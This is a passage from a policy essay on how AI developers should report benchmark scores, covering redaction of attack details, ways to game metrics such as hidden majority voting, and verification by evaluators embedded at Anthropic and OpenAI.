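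The length of a report is easier to deal with. Policy specialists told Reuel and colleagues that they had little time for technical details, so the Evaluation Cards system has a plain-language summary and a separate research view of the same data. A developer with 40 benchmarks could likewise write one page for each result it advertises and put the rest in a data file. Reuel and colleagues also warn that evaluators have rarely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. Testing software should therefore produce most of the report from its logs, and people should write the parts that need judgement.

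Some details could help an attacker. STREAM proposes leaving them out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party, and publishing that party's statement. Success counts are usually less dangerous than the attacks themselves, so companies can often publish the counts immediately. The name of the worst setting is more sensitive because attackers would learn where to look. A company could publish the rate immediately and withhold the name until it has fixed the weakness.

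Developers may also object that the norms would make them reveal trade secrets, such as the design of a harness or the number of models they trained. The number of variants tested on one benchmark reveals much less than the variants' designs would, and readers need that number to judge the best variant's score. Developers have a stronger case for keeping a harness private. They can still publish a score from it if they say that outsiders can't reproduce the result and also report a score from a public harness.

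The objection that is hardest to answer is that developers will learn to game the primary metric. If single-attempt scores get the most attention, a developer can run several attempts internally and report them as one. Suppose a product based on model A secretly takes a majority vote over five answers to each question. Its single-attempt score could rise from 79% to about 89% without any change to the model.

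A score produced by a vote among five answers is legitimate if the product customers use also takes that vote, because they will see more correct answers. It is misleading if the voting happens only in the test harness. A good definition of an attempt is everything the product does between receiving a request and giving its final answer. The report should state the full cost of that process, which would show that the product does roughly five times as much work as it would for a single answer. Companies that followed rules on non-GAAP profits may have moved costs from one category to another, and AI developers could find similar ways around this definition, so it will need revising.

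A company can also game the norms by running private trials first and then declaring the most favourable metric. The declaration would be accurately dated but worthless as evidence. Only someone who can see when the company ran its earlier tests can detect this.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, two developers began to give outsiders closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

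OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators with this kind of access could check the parts of a report that outsiders have to take on trust. They could compare the list of versions with the company's records of past runs, and the date of the declaration with the date of the first test. But this depends on the scope of their access. An evaluator with permission to study one model's behaviour may never see the results of the versions the company dropped.

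If a company redacts the wording of an attack, readers can still use the success rate, but if it redacts the number of variants tested, they can't judge how much selection raised the best score. A company could reasonably regard both as confidential, so a right to redact "confidential information" could cover the facts that verification is meant to establish. The evaluator should therefore state where the company removed something, what kind of information it was, and whether the removal affects any conclusion.

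Launch scores get most of their attention in the first few days, so if the verifier's report comes out a month later, most readers will already have seen the unverified number. The developer could label the score "not yet verified" at launch and add the result of the check to its corrections log. The verifier should also disclose any delay the developer asked for and whether it granted the request.

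Evaluators who depend on a company for access have some reason to avoid conflict with it, even if it can't veto their reports. They should disclose who pays them and who can end the arrangement. Because METR is present at both companies, it could more easily notice when they calculate similar scores differently, although confidentiality may prevent it from publishing the comparison.

In a useful verification statement, the evaluator might report that it recalculated the headline score from every attempt, matched the list of versions to the company's logs, and did not check the answer key. It might also report that the company removed two descriptions of attacks, neither of which affected a published figure. The audits Illinois will require from 2028 could produce statements like this if auditors examine the runs behind a company's scores. If they examine only the company's procedures, as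 GIPS verifiers do, readers won't know whether a particular number is right.
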